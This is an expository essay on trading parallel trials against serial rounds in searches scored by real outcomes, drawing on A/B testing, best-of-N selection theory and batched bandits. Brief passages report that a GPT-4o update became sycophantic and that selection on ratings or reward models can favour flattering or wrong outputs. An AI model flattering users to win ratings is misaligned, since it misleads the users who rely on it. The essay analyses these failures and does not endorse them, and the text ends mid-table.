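# Can massive parallel deployment replace fast serial iteration in searches scored by real outcomes?

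## What are breadth and depth in a search scored by real outcomes?

Developers improve many products, policies and AI systems by trial and error. They put a variant into use, see what happens, and use the result to decide what to try next. This is an outcome-scored search when each candidate's score comes from what happens in the world rather than from an in-house test. A developer with more resources can add breadth by running more trials at the same time, or depth by running more rounds, so that later trials build on the results of earlier ones. Work in optimization theory, population genetics and machine learning bears on how far extra trials can replace extra rounds. This matters in practice because extra trials are often cheap, while extra rounds take time that more money can't always reduce.

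Suppose a company runs an AI assistant with a million users and wants to make it more helpful. It writes 1,000 variants, gives each to 1,000 users, and asks every user for a rating a week later. It then uses the million ratings to write new variants and repeats the process. The company needs users' ratings because people are bad at predicting what will work. In *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) report that only one third of the ideas Microsoft tested on its experimentation platform improved their target metrics. They also recommend running any test for at least a week to capture a full weekly cycle.

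OpenAI has updated ChatGPT in roughly this way. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company often tests many small training adjustments separately, combines them into one updated model, and then runs an A/B test, which splits users at random between the old and new versions. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year.

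### Rounds and the clock

A trial is one use of one candidate that returns one score. In the example, a trial is one user's week with one variant. A round is a set of trials that the searcher chooses before knowing any of their results. Breadth is the number of trials running at the same time in one round, which is a million in the example. Depth is the number of rounds, each of which can depend on the results of earlier ones. The feedback delay is the time from starting a trial to having a usable score.

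In a round, as Brânzei and Li (2021) formally define it in *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds*, the searcher submits a batch of queries and waits for the answers before choosing the next batch. A query can therefore depend only on answers from earlier rounds. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, call the number of rounds "adaptivity" and point out that it is a lower bound on a parallel algorithm's running time on any machine.

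In an outcome-scored search the floor comes from the calendar:

depth ≤ time available ÷ feedback delay

A week's delay allows 52 rounds a year, and a delay of five hours allows about 1,750. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a full cycle of roughly five hours for Composer, a coding model that Cursor retrains on its users' responses. Users usually react within an hour, and the rest of the cycle is spent processing the data and updating, checking and deploying the model. Dividing a year by the feedback delay therefore gives a ceiling, and the real number of rounds is lower whenever the searcher needs time to act on the scores. OpenAI's five major updates in a year are far fewer than the 52 that weekly feedback would permit.

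If scores take a week, a search can build on its own results at most 52 times a year, even if the company starts a new batch every day. Tuesday's batch cannot use the results of Monday's, so the company ends up with seven staggered searches that each advance one step per week. Faster scores would raise the limit, but they usually require a proxy, an early signal that stands in for a slower, more important outcome. The risk is that improving the proxy may not improve the outcome.

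### What runs in parallel

"Parallel" covers several practices that do quite different things for a search.

The most obvious form of breadth is trying different candidates at once. *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (Lehre and Sudholt, 2019) studies this case in the abstract, with a fixed number of candidates per round, none of which can draw on the results of others in the same round. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues) describes a similar everyday practice at large technology companies, which run hundreds of experiments at once, each on millions of users, at a marginal cost approaching zero.

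Trying one candidate on many users only reduces noise. If the company measures approval as a yes or no from each user, and about half of users approve, the typical error in a variant's measured approval rate is √(0.25/m) for m users. With 1,000 users per variant, that is 1.6 percentage points. If the company tested only two variants, with half a million users each, the error would fall to 0.07 points, but the company would have explored almost nothing. With the same million users, testing more variants leaves fewer users to measure each one precisely, and halving the error takes four times as many users per variant.

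This is why statistical significance is still a concern for services with enormous traffic. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) calls this condition "data-rich but information-poor", meaning that each observation carries very little information. The size of change a test can detect also depends on the metric. In an example from Kohavi and Longbotham, a two-week test on 100,000 users may detect a 1% change in one metric but nothing smaller than 3% in another.

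Finally, each user can run a short loop of their own, with the results merged later. Suppose the assistant adapts to each user daily for a week, using that user's reactions, and the company then merges the million versions into one. Each version has gone through seven sequential steps, although the company has merged only once.

Machine learning has an exact version of this. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model by many small, noisy steps, each in a direction estimated from a sample of data. *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?* (2020) compares two ways to divide this work among M workers. In local SGD, the workers start from the same model, take K steps each without communicating, average their models, and repeat for R rounds. Each worker takes K × R steps in sequence, and the total work is K × R × M gradient computations. Minibatch SGD does the same K × M computations per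 round, but does them all at a single point and averages the results into one step. It therefore takes only R steps in all, each more accurate than a local SGD step. It is not obvious which method is better.

Local loops work well in at least one important setting, training language models across loosely connected clusters of computers. One method for this, DiLoCo, merges the clusters' models only once every H steps, which cuts communication by a factor of roughly H. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites evidence that DiLoCo can match or beat ordinary training, in which the machines synchronize at every step, for the same computing budget. But a DiLoCo worker already has its training data and can compute each step without waiting for anyone. If a user's verdict takes a week to arrive, the user's own loop is no faster than the company's, so local loops add depth only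 where some quicker local signal exists.

### What the searcher does with the scores

After a round, the searcher can use only the top result or learn from the others too. Keeping the best means picking the top-scoring candidate and discarding everything else about the round. The (1+λ) evolutionary algorithm, which Lehre and Sudholt analyse, works this way. It makes λ copies of the current best candidate with small random changes, scores them all, and replaces it with the best copy if that copy scores at least as well.

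Pooled learning uses all the results, good and bad, to work out what to try next. Suppose the company's variants differ in ten yes-or-no settings, such as whether the assistant asks a clarifying question before it answers. Ten settings make 1,024 combinations, with a little under 1,000 users each. Keeping the best selects one combination from those few ratings, and some of its lead will be luck. Pooled learning can compare, for each setting, the half-million users who had it on with the half-million who had it off, so every rating contributes to ten comparisons.

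Averages of this kind can mislead when settings interact. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. A searcher can also look for interactions in the pooled data, which requires many more comparisons, or test the combination in a later round, which uses up depth.

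Pooled learning and depth are compatible. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a loop in which a deployed model collects records of its interactions, the developer trains the model on lessons extracted from those records, and the updated model is deployed again to collect better records.

### Work, speed-up and Amdahl's law

Computer scientists measure a parallel computation by its work and its depth. *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms* defines work as the total number of operations and depth as the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2022) give the example of adding up a list of numbers. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, which is the work. The depth is ten, because 512 processors can add 512 pairs at once, then 256, and so on, finishing in ten steps. Adding more processors would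 not make this faster, since no step has more than 512 additions.

In an outcome-scored search, total work is the total number of trials, which equals breadth times depth if every round is the same size. Speed-up is how many times fewer rounds, or how much less time, a parallel search needs than a serial one for the same result. For example, a serial search that needs 1,000 trials of one week each takes about nineteen years. If running 100 trials per round cuts the number of rounds to ten, the search takes ten weeks and still uses 1,000 trials. That is a linear speed-up, which is ordinarily the best possible. If the search needs 200 rounds of 100 trials instead, the speed-up is only five, the search takes nearly four years, and total work rises to 20,000 trials.

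How broad a search can get before it needs more trials in total depends on the problem and the search method. Lehre and Sudholt define this limit as a cut-off point for the class of algorithms they study. Up to that breadth, the best algorithm needs proportionally fewer rounds for about the same total number of trials; beyond it, the total grows. *Analysis of Speedups in Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization* (2011) looks for the same limit in "island" searches, where separate populations evolve side by side, and the limit also varies with the problem there.

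Breadth can sometimes replace depth, and we can calculate how many extra queries this takes. Brânzei and Li consider a searcher looking for a local minimum (a point no higher than its neighbours) among n points on a line. With k rounds, the searcher needs on the order of n^(1/k) queries. For a million points, one round takes about a million queries, two rounds take on the order of a thousand, and three take on the order of a hundred. One round can therefore replace two, but it takes roughly a thousand times as many queries. The two-round method checks every thousandth point, then all the points around the lowest one found.

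Other problems are harder to split into parallel work. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one. The total computation may be equal, but extra processors speed up only the easy stack, because many of its blanks can be filled in independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others. The paper adds that a problem that is serial in the worst case may still have parallel solutions for most instances that occur in practice, or an approximate parallel solution that is good enough.

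Most real projects mix the two sorts of work, and Amdahl's law describes the mixture. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence and N workers can share the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

If one engineer needs 21 days to prepare a round of variants and users then need 7 days to produce scores, the round takes 28 days, a quarter of which is waiting. Three engineers finish the preparation in 7 days, so the round takes 14 days, a speed-up of two. With 21 engineers, the round takes 8 days, a speed-up of 3.5. Adding more engineers can't raise the speed-up above four, because the 7 days of waiting remain.

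Amdahl (1967) made the argument about computers, without an equation. Managing data took up about 40% of the instructions that machines executed, and this work appeared to be sequential. He estimated that even if special-purpose design cut that share by half or slightly more, the rest would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

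The law assumes a job of fixed size, but a company with 21 engineers could make the job bigger. The engineers could prepare 21 times as many variants in the original 21 days and, given enough users, test them all in the same week. This adds breadth, but the round still takes 28 days, and whether the company benefits depends on how useful the extra variants are.

### Why people disagree about it

Some writers on AI expect slow, costly feedback from the world to hold such searches back. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre would get better at benchmarks but not at most real tasks. Getting good at those tasks would take "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". Most of the essay defends the need for real-world data, which I think is a separate claim from the need for serial time.

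A million users can supply a great deal of real data in one week, so needing real data does not by itself mean that the data must be collected in sequence.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) suggests that models could learn continually from deployment "at an unprecedented scale" by using the follow-up messages that users send in ordinary conversations as a training signal, though it does not address Reed's argument. Its method improved models using raw conversations, with no ratings or preference labels. A related dispute is whether millions of AI copies could make up for slow feedback.

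Whether more queries per round can reduce the number of rounds depends on the problem. Balkanski and Singer recall that for one well-studied family of selection problems, researchers cut the number of rounds from one proportional to the size of the problem to one proportional to its logarithm, an exponential improvement. Their own result concerns minimizing bowl-shaped functions with many variables. There, over a long stretch of rounds, even a very large number of queries per round guarantees essentially no faster progress than a single query per round.

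## How much does one very large round gain?

The simplest way to use breadth is to run a single round, keep the best candidate and stop. The winner is usually much better than an average candidate, but its lead grows very slowly as the round gets larger.

### The best of N

Suppose the company can write any number of variants of its assistant, that their true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and that every score is exact. The share of variants more than z standard deviations above average falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among N variants, the expected number above that point is about N × e^(−z²/2), which drops to one when z = √(2 ln N). This gives the usual estimate of how far the best variant stands above the average one:

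gain ≈ σ√(2 ln N)

The estimate σ√(2 ln N) is also an upper limit on the expected gain. If quality is measured from the average, then for any positive t, e^(t × best) can't exceed the sum of e^(t × quality) over all N variants, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected gain is at most (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper about random walks on networks, gives this limit and a correction term for independent variants. For a million variants, the correction lowers the estimate from 5.26σ to 4.88σ.

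The expected value has no exact formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to compute it, and numerical methods like these give the following values.

| Candidates | Expected gain | σ√(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1 million | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |
| 1 billion | 6.1σ | 6.44σ |

Going from a million candidates to a billion adds only about 1.2σ. It would take more than ten billion candidates to double the gain from a thousand.

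The best candidates in a large round also score close together. An expansion in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Regression Codes* (2026) gives the gap between the best and second-best of N candidates as about σ/√(2 ln N). With a million candidates, that gap is 0.19σ, and the tenth-best is only about 0.54σ behind the best, so picking the wrong one of the top ten loses little.

### The same limit in bits

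Learning which of N candidates won gives a searcher at most log2 N bits, since that many yes-or-no answers can single out any one of N items. That is about 20 bits for a million candidates and 30 for a billion. If a product has 50 yes-or-no settings and any of the 2^50 combinations could be the best, a searcher who learns only the winner of each million-candidate round needs at least three rounds to find it. The losing scores contain more information, but a searcher who keeps only the winner discards them.

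Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, connects information to quality. He measures how far selection shifts the distribution of outputs away from what the generator normally produces. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Keeping the best of N shifts the distribution by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, and the gain satisfies

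gain ≤ σ√(2 × divergence)

For a million candidates, the divergence is at most 12.8 nats, so the gain is at most 5.06σ, close to the exact value of 4.86σ. The inequality applies to any method that shifts the distribution by the same amount, including reinforcement learning and cleverer selection rules. It requires that quality have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The information gained can also be smaller than a large N suggests. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, picking the better one conveys one bit, however many samples the searcher draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 nats (one bit), while the usual formula grows without limit as N increases.

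### Dividing a million trials

Real scores are noisy, so the company has to decide how many of its million trials to spend on new variants and how many on measuring each one again. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in one trial and m the number of trials per variant. The share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences in quality is

r = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²/m)

Noise widens the spread of observed scores by a factor of 1/√r, so the top score's lead grows by the same factor. On average, only a fraction r of that lead is real. The true gain is therefore √r times the noise-free gain.

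Suppose the noise in a single trial is ten times the spread in quality. This happens if users answer yes or no to whether they approve, about half say yes, and the variants' true approval rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, because a single answer then has a standard deviation of 50 points. If we treat the noise as normal, the possible splits of a million trials compare as follows.

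| Variants | Trials each | Real share of variance | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.5σ |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50% | 2.7σ |
| 2,000 | 500 | 83% | 3.1σ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91% | 3.1σ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99% | 2.5σ |

With one trial per variant, the winner appears to be 49σ better than average but is really about half a σ better. With actual yes-or-no answers, the gain would be only about 0.1σ, because half a million variants would tie for first. The best split is around 2,000 variants, though anything between 1,000 and 3,000 gives a gain within 2% of the best. If the variants' approval rates had a standard deviation of one point instead of five, the best split would be about 150 variants, for a gain of 2.3 points.

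Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, simulated this choice for a company that can release only one of the ideas it tests. The return rose with the number of ideas and then fell. If the company tests too few, it misses very good ideas, and if it tests too many, the top score owes more to luck than to quality (the winner's curse). But if Netflix can release every idea that works, and extra tests cost nothing, it should run several orders of magnitude more tests than it does, each on far fewer users.

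The √r rule assumes that every variant's score is equally noisy. If bad candidates have more variable scores than good ones, a larger round can choose a worse winner. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied this in language models that generate many answers to a question and return the one that a reward model, a program trained to grade answers, scores highest. When both groups' scores are normal, wrong answers overtake right ones at roughly

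N = exp(d² ÷ 2w²)

where d is the right answers' lead in average score and w is how much larger the wrong answers' standard deviation is. If right answers lead by 2 points on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates.

This pattern seems to be common. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy sometimes rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. A company that selects on user ratings faces the same danger if a few bad variants, such as flattering ones, get very high ratings.

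### One round of a million or ten of 100,000

Suppose the company splits its million trials into ten rounds of 100,000, varying the previous winner in each round. With exact scores, the best of 100,000 gains about 4.4σ. If the spread stays the same in every round and the gains add up, ten rounds gain about 44σ, compared with 4.9σ for one round of a million.

The difference arises because each additional σ within a single round takes many more candidates than the one before. Moving the expected winner from 4σ to 5σ takes roughly 90 times as many candidates, while moving it from zero to 1σ takes only a few. Each new round starts over, so its first σ of gain again takes only a few candidates. To gain 44σ in one round, the company would need more than 10^400 candidates.

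Noise hardly changes the comparison. With noise ten times the spread, a round of 100,000 trials gains the most, 2.5σ, when the trials are divided among about 300 variants. Ten such rounds gain 25σ, compared with 3.1σ for a single round of a million trials. The total number of trials matters much less than the number of rounds. With exact scores, ten rounds of 1,000 trials each would gain 32σ with a hundredth of the million trials.

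The first condition, that each winner can be varied again with the same spread, will often fail. Sudijono and colleagues note that ideas for an already optimized product tend to have small effects, while a less developed product offers many big wins. But ten rounds would still gain more than the single round unless the spread shrank by about 90% after each one. If the spread halved each time, ten rounds would gain 8.8σ.

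Variants of a good product may also be worse on average than the original. If one in three is an improvement, as with the ideas Microsoft tested, and their quality is normally distributed, the average variant is 0.43σ worse than the original. Each round then gains about 4σ instead of 4.4σ.

The second condition, that gains add up, fails when quality has a ceiling. In the approval example, σ is 5 points, so a gain of 25σ would be 125 points, but a product with 50% approval can gain at most 50. If each round added 2.5σ, or 12.5 points, approval would reach that ceiling after four rounds. The single large round would raise approval by about 16 points.

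Even when both conditions fail, extra rounds can't reduce what the best strategy achieves with a given number of trials, because a searcher with ten rounds can always ignore the early results and draw all million candidates from the original source. But if feedback takes a week, using ten rounds instead of one lengthens the search from one week to ten.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) compared one large parallel round with 50 serial rounds, each with a total budget of 25,600 attempts. Both searches used a language model to look for mathematical constructions, each scored by the bound it proves. The single round kept the best of its independent attempts. The serial search made 512 attempts per round, started new attempts from promising earlier ones, and retrained the model after each round.

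The 50-round method beat the single round on a 1955 Erdős problem about overlaps between sets of numbers and on two autocorrelation inequality problems. On the Erdős problem, it improved the best human bound by 0.000051, while the single round improved it by 0.000021. On one of the autocorrelation problems, the 50-round method set a new record, while the single round failed to match the best human result.

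These improvements are measured from a record, not from an average attempt, so they don't directly test the 44σ calculation. The win was also not due to depth alone, because the model was retrained. OpenEvolve, a program that reuses earlier attempts without retraining, beat the single large round on both autocorrelation problems but lost to it on the Erdős problem. OpenEvolve's long prompts put it at a disadvantage by leaving the model too little room to finish many of its answers.

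### When a few candidates are far better than the rest

Extreme quality is very rare under a normal distribution, but other distributions give quite different answers. Yano and colleagues explain a classical theorem that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three patterns. Light-tailed distributions such as the normal follow one, heavy-tailed distributions another, and distributions with a firm upper limit the third.

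If candidate quality has an upper limit, the best candidate in a large round is usually close to it, so extra candidates add almost nothing. For example, if quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 candidates averages 0.999.

A large round gains more under some light-tailed distributions than under the normal. If the share of candidates above a given quality falls exponentially, the best of N grows in proportion to ln N, rather than to the square root of ln N as it does for the normal. Lehre and Sudholt prove an upper limit of this kind that holds even when the trials depend on one another. For an exponential distribution, the best of a thousand candidates gains about 6.5σ and the best of a million about 13.4σ.

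The gain from one very large round depends most on how heavy the tail of candidate quality is. Suppose the share of candidates with quality above x falls as x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The quality of the best of N candidates then grows as N^(1/α). When α is 3, going from a thousand candidates to a million makes the best one ten times better. Under a normal distribution, the same increase makes the best candidate's gain over the average candidate only 1.5 times as large.

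This also narrows the advantage of many rounds. If gains add across rounds and each round draws from the same distribution, ten rounds of N/10 trials gain 10^(1 − 1/α) times as much as one round of N. This factor is 4.6 when α is 3, and 3.2 when α is 2. The advantage disappears as α approaches 1, because almost all of the progress then comes from the single best candidate, and it no longer matters which round it appears in.

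Tails also affect how a company should divide its users among trials. Sudijono and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Azevedo and colleagues of companies that can release every successful idea. When the tails are heavy enough, the best plan is to spread users equally over all the available ideas, because an exceptional idea will stand out even in a small test. With lighter tails and few users, it can be better to put everyone into one test. The three Netflix programmes that Sudijono and colleagues examined were modelled with normal distributions, but a company can easily get the tail wrong because few past tests would have produced such extreme results.

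### When candidates resemble one another

A million variants written by one language model amount to fewer than a million independent ideas, because they share the model's tendencies. Some of what makes one variant good or bad is the same for all of them.

Suppose every pair of candidates has a correlation of ρ in quality. Each candidate's quality is then the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Selection can't improve the shared part, because it is the same for every candidate. The gain is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what independent candidates would give.

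Even moderate correlation between candidates makes most of a large round redundant. When ρ is 0.5, the best of a million candidates gains 3.4σ, about as much as the best of 2,000 independent ones. When ρ is 0.9, it gains 1.54σ, about as much as the best of ten independent ones. Smaller rounds lose the same fraction of their gain, so correlation is not in itself a reason to prefer one large round or many small ones. But drawing candidates from a more varied source can help more than adding candidates.

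Sampling a language model many times solves more problems than sampling it once, but not all of them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. With 256 attempts, at least one was right on 88% of the problems.

All 256 attempts failed on 12% of the problems, which would almost never happen if each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success. It happened because attempts at the same problem share its difficulty, so their results are correlated. Bay and Yearick estimate this correlation at 0.4 to 0.6 across several models and sets of problems. If candidate quality is normally distributed, a correlation in that range would reduce the gain to 63% to 77% of what independent candidates would give.

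On a given problem, whether one attempt succeeds is almost uncorrelated with whether the next one does, but the 256 attempts typically produced only about 13 distinct answers. This repetition matters most when nobody can check which answer is right. Choosing the most common answer succeeded on only 45% of the problems, and voting improved little after about 64 attempts. A search scored by real outcomes can do better than voting if the outcome clearly identifies a success, and could then solve up to 88% of the problems.

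Using several different models doesn't guarantee independence either. Bay and Yearick cite measurements of nine models acting as judges. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, so together the nine were worth about two independent votes.

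## Which searches can be finished in one round or a few?

A searcher who keeps only the best candidate from a huge round gains little from its size, but using all the results can help much more. In some searches, one round, or four or five, gives an answer about as good as any serial search could reach. The number of rounds needed depends largely on what each trial reveals about untried candidates.

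A combination lock is a simple way to compare kinds of feedback. Suppose the lock hides a string of n binary digits, and in each trial we enter a string and read the response. One version only opens or stays closed. Another displays the number of correct digits. A third displays the number of correct digits before the first error. This third version needs many rounds, and the next section covers it.

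### A lock that opens or stays closed

If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a failed trial rules out one string and gives no hint about the others. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, calls this problem Needle. The best strategy is to try strings in random order without repeats, which takes (2^n + 1)/2 trials on average. The searcher needs earlier results only to know when to stop.

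Parallel trials can therefore fully replace serial ones. A lock with 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possible strings. At one trial a week, opening it takes about 10,000 years on average. With 1,000 trials a week it takes about ten years, and with all 1,048,576 at once it takes a week. The only waste is that running every trial at once rules out stopping early, which roughly doubles the average number of trials.

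But even a perfect speed-up may not make the search feasible, because every extra digit doubles the number of strings. A 30-digit lock has more than a billion strings, and a searcher with a million trials a week would need about ten years on average to open it.

### A lock that counts correct digits

If the lock displays the number of correct digits, the searcher can enter a string, change one digit at a time, and see whether the count goes up or down. None of these strings depends on an earlier count, so the searcher can write them all down in advance. Erdős and Rényi, in *On Two Problems of Information Theory*, list n strings that identify any hidden n-digit string: all ones, then all ones with only the first digit changed, then with only the second changed, and so on up to the second-to-last. The first count gives the total number of ones, so the last digit follows from the rest, and one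 round of n trials is enough.

Choosing the strings better reduces the number of trials. Erdős and Rényi show that four strings are enough for any five-digit lock: 11111, 11100, 01010 and 01101. Suppose the counts are 2, 2, 3 and 4.

| String entered | Correct digits | Possible strings left |
|---|---|---|
| 11111 | 2 | 10 |
| 11100 | 2 | 6 |
| 01010 | 3 | 3 |
| 01101 | 4 | 1 |

The first count means the hidden string has two ones. The second means one is among the first three digits and the other among the last two, which leaves six possibilities. Only 10010, 01001 and 00110 match 01010 in three places, and of these only 01001 matches 01101 in four. The searcher can run all four trials at the same time because it solves the answers together, like simultaneous equations. It then opens the lock by entering 01001, which it already knows will work.

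The saving grows with the length of the string. Mathematicians studied this in the 1960s as a coin-weighing problem, in which some coins are false and a scale shows how many false coins are in any group placed on it. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) describes a design by Bernt Lindström that fixes all the groups in advance and identifies the false coins among k × 2^(k−1) coins in 2^k − 1 weighings. The design needs 15 weighings for 32 coins and 255 for 1,024.

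The same design works for the lock with one extra trial, a string of all ones. That trial shows how many ones the hidden string has, which lets the searcher convert each of the other counts into the number of ones among the positions chosen for that trial. One round of 256 trials therefore identifies a 1,024-digit string, while the lock that only opens or stays closed could take 2^1,024 trials.

For very long strings, the smallest number of trials that always works in one round is about

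2n ÷ log2 n

Erdős and Rényi proved that no one-round design can do better, and Lindström, and independently Cantor and Mills, found designs that reach this limit. A 1,024-digit string contains 1,024 bits of information. Most counts fall close to 512, with a standard deviation of 16, so a typical count supplies only about six bits, compared with the ten it could supply if all 1,025 possible values were equally likely. One round therefore needs at least 170 trials.

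Extra rounds would save little here. Doerr gives a lower limit of about n ÷ log2 n trials for any strategy, however many rounds it uses, so for long strings a fully serial search could save at most about half the trials. The choice of strings to test hardly matters either, because Erdős and Rényi proved that about 2n ÷ log2 n random strings will identify the hidden one with a probability as close to one as the searcher likes.

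More detailed feedback can reduce the number of trials further. In another of Doerr's examples, the digits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the score is the total value of the correct ones. Every combination of correct digits gives a different total, so one trial reveals the whole string.

A product behaves like the counting lock if each of its settings adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other settings are. Suppose a company's assistant has 50 yes-or-no settings, each of which raises or lowers approval by half a percentage point. The company gives a million users random combinations and pools their ratings. Its estimate of each setting's effect then has a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, so one round almost certainly finds the right value for all 50. If the company learned only which combination won each round, it would need at least three rounds.

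### Choosing from a fixed menu

A searcher with a fixed list of options can always finish in one round by testing each option enough times. For example, testing 1,000 variants on about 212,000 users each, or 212 million in total, is enough to find one within one percentage point of the best with 95% confidence. Extra rounds save trials because the searcher can drop bad options early. About 2,000 users per variant would be enough to drop those ten points worse than the best.

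The number of trials matters especially when bad options harm the people in them. A bandit problem models this situation as a searcher choosing repeatedly among K options whose average payoffs are unknown and observed with noise. The searcher's loss is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always choosing the best option. If it can update after each of T trials, its loss in the worst case grows as √(KT).

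Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, asked what happens when the searcher has only a few rounds. Their main example was clinical trials, where doctors treat groups of patients at the same time and use each group's results to design the next trial. They solved the case of two options. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the answer to any number of options. Apart from logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss with M rounds grows as

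√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The exponent falls quickly towards one half, its value for a fully adaptive search. For a billion trials, the part of the loss that depends on T is as follows.

| Rounds | Exponent | Loss | Compared with full adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 31,600 times |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1,000,000 | 32 times |
| 3 | 4/7 | 139,000 | 4.4 times |
| 4 | 8/15 | 63,000 | 2.0 times |
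| 5 | 16/31 | 44,000 | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 32/63 | 37,000 | 1.2 times |
| 1 billion | 1/2 | 31,600 | 1 |

In a search of T trials, about log2(log2 T) rounds are therefore enough for the loss to grow with T almost as slowly as it would with one round per trial. For a billion trials, that is 4.9, or about five rounds.

The exponent comes from choosing round sizes so that the searcher loses about the same amount in every round. Suppose there are two options and the first round has a trials. The searcher knows nothing yet, so it may lose up to about a. After t trials, it knows each option's average to within about 1/√t, so any option it hasn't dropped is at most about 1/√t worse than the best. If the next round ends at trial a√t, the searcher again loses up to about a. The rounds therefore end at a, a^(3/2), a^(7/4) and so on, and the last of M rounds ends at a^(2 − 2^(1−M)). Setting this equal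 to T gives the formula.

With five rounds and a billion trials, the rounds end after about 44,000, 9.3 million, 135 million, 512 million and 1 billion trials. The searcher drops clearly inferior options after each round and uses only the leader in the last one, so only the first four rounds help it choose. Five equal rounds would be much worse, because the first would run 200 million trials on options the searcher knew nothing about. Gao and colleagues proved that choosing each round's size in light of earlier results can't do substantially better than a fixed schedule of growing rounds.

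These results concern the worst case, in which the options are hard to tell apart. When one of two options is better by half a unit, a fully adaptive searcher notices almost at once and loses only tens or hundreds. The five-round schedule loses about 11,000 in its first round alone. To match full adaptivity in easy cases too, the searcher needs a number of rounds proportional to log T. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) gives a method whose loss is about T^(1/M) times the fully adaptive loss. For a billion trials, this factor is 63 with five rounds and 2.7 with 21.

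The payoffs also have to stay the same during the search. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that if payoffs can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, matching a fully adaptive searcher takes at least on the order of √(T/K) rounds. With K = 10 options and T = 1 billion trials, that is at least about 10,000 rounds instead of five. A searcher who fixes the round sizes in advance needs on the order of T/K rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, or about 100 million. Real users' preferences usually change more slowly than this worst case allows, but a company whose users are changing quickly can't rely on the five-round result.

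The searcher must also remember what it learned about each option. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, proved that a searcher with K options that carries only W bits between rounds needs on the order of K/W rounds to keep its worst-case loss close to the minimum. A million options and 1,000 bits would require about 1,000 rounds. Most companies can avoid this limit, since 30 bits for each of a million options fit in less than four megabytes. It matters more for a searcher that keeps only the winner of each round and discards the other results.

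The loss is still large when there are very many options, because it grows with √K, where K is the number of options. Fifty on/off settings, for example, have 2^50 combinations, far more than a billion trials could test. But if payoffs are a linear function of d known features, the loss depends mainly on d and hardly at all on K. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Ji and Zhou, 2022) showed that a searcher can then come within logarithmic factors of the best fully adaptive result in log2(log2 T) + 1 rounds, rounded up, where T is the number of trials. For a billion trials, that is six rounds.

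### A million learners who share results

Splitting the trials among many learners raises a similar question about how often they need to share results. In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2018) studied k learners who test the same options to find one whose average payoff is within ε of the best. The paper measures the speed-up by how many fewer trials each learner needs than a learner working alone. For a million learners and ε = 0.01, the results are as follows, apart from logarithmic factors.

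| Exchanges of results | Speed-up | For a million learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1, at the end | √k | 1,000 |
| 2 | ε^(2/R) × k, with R = 2 | 10,000 |
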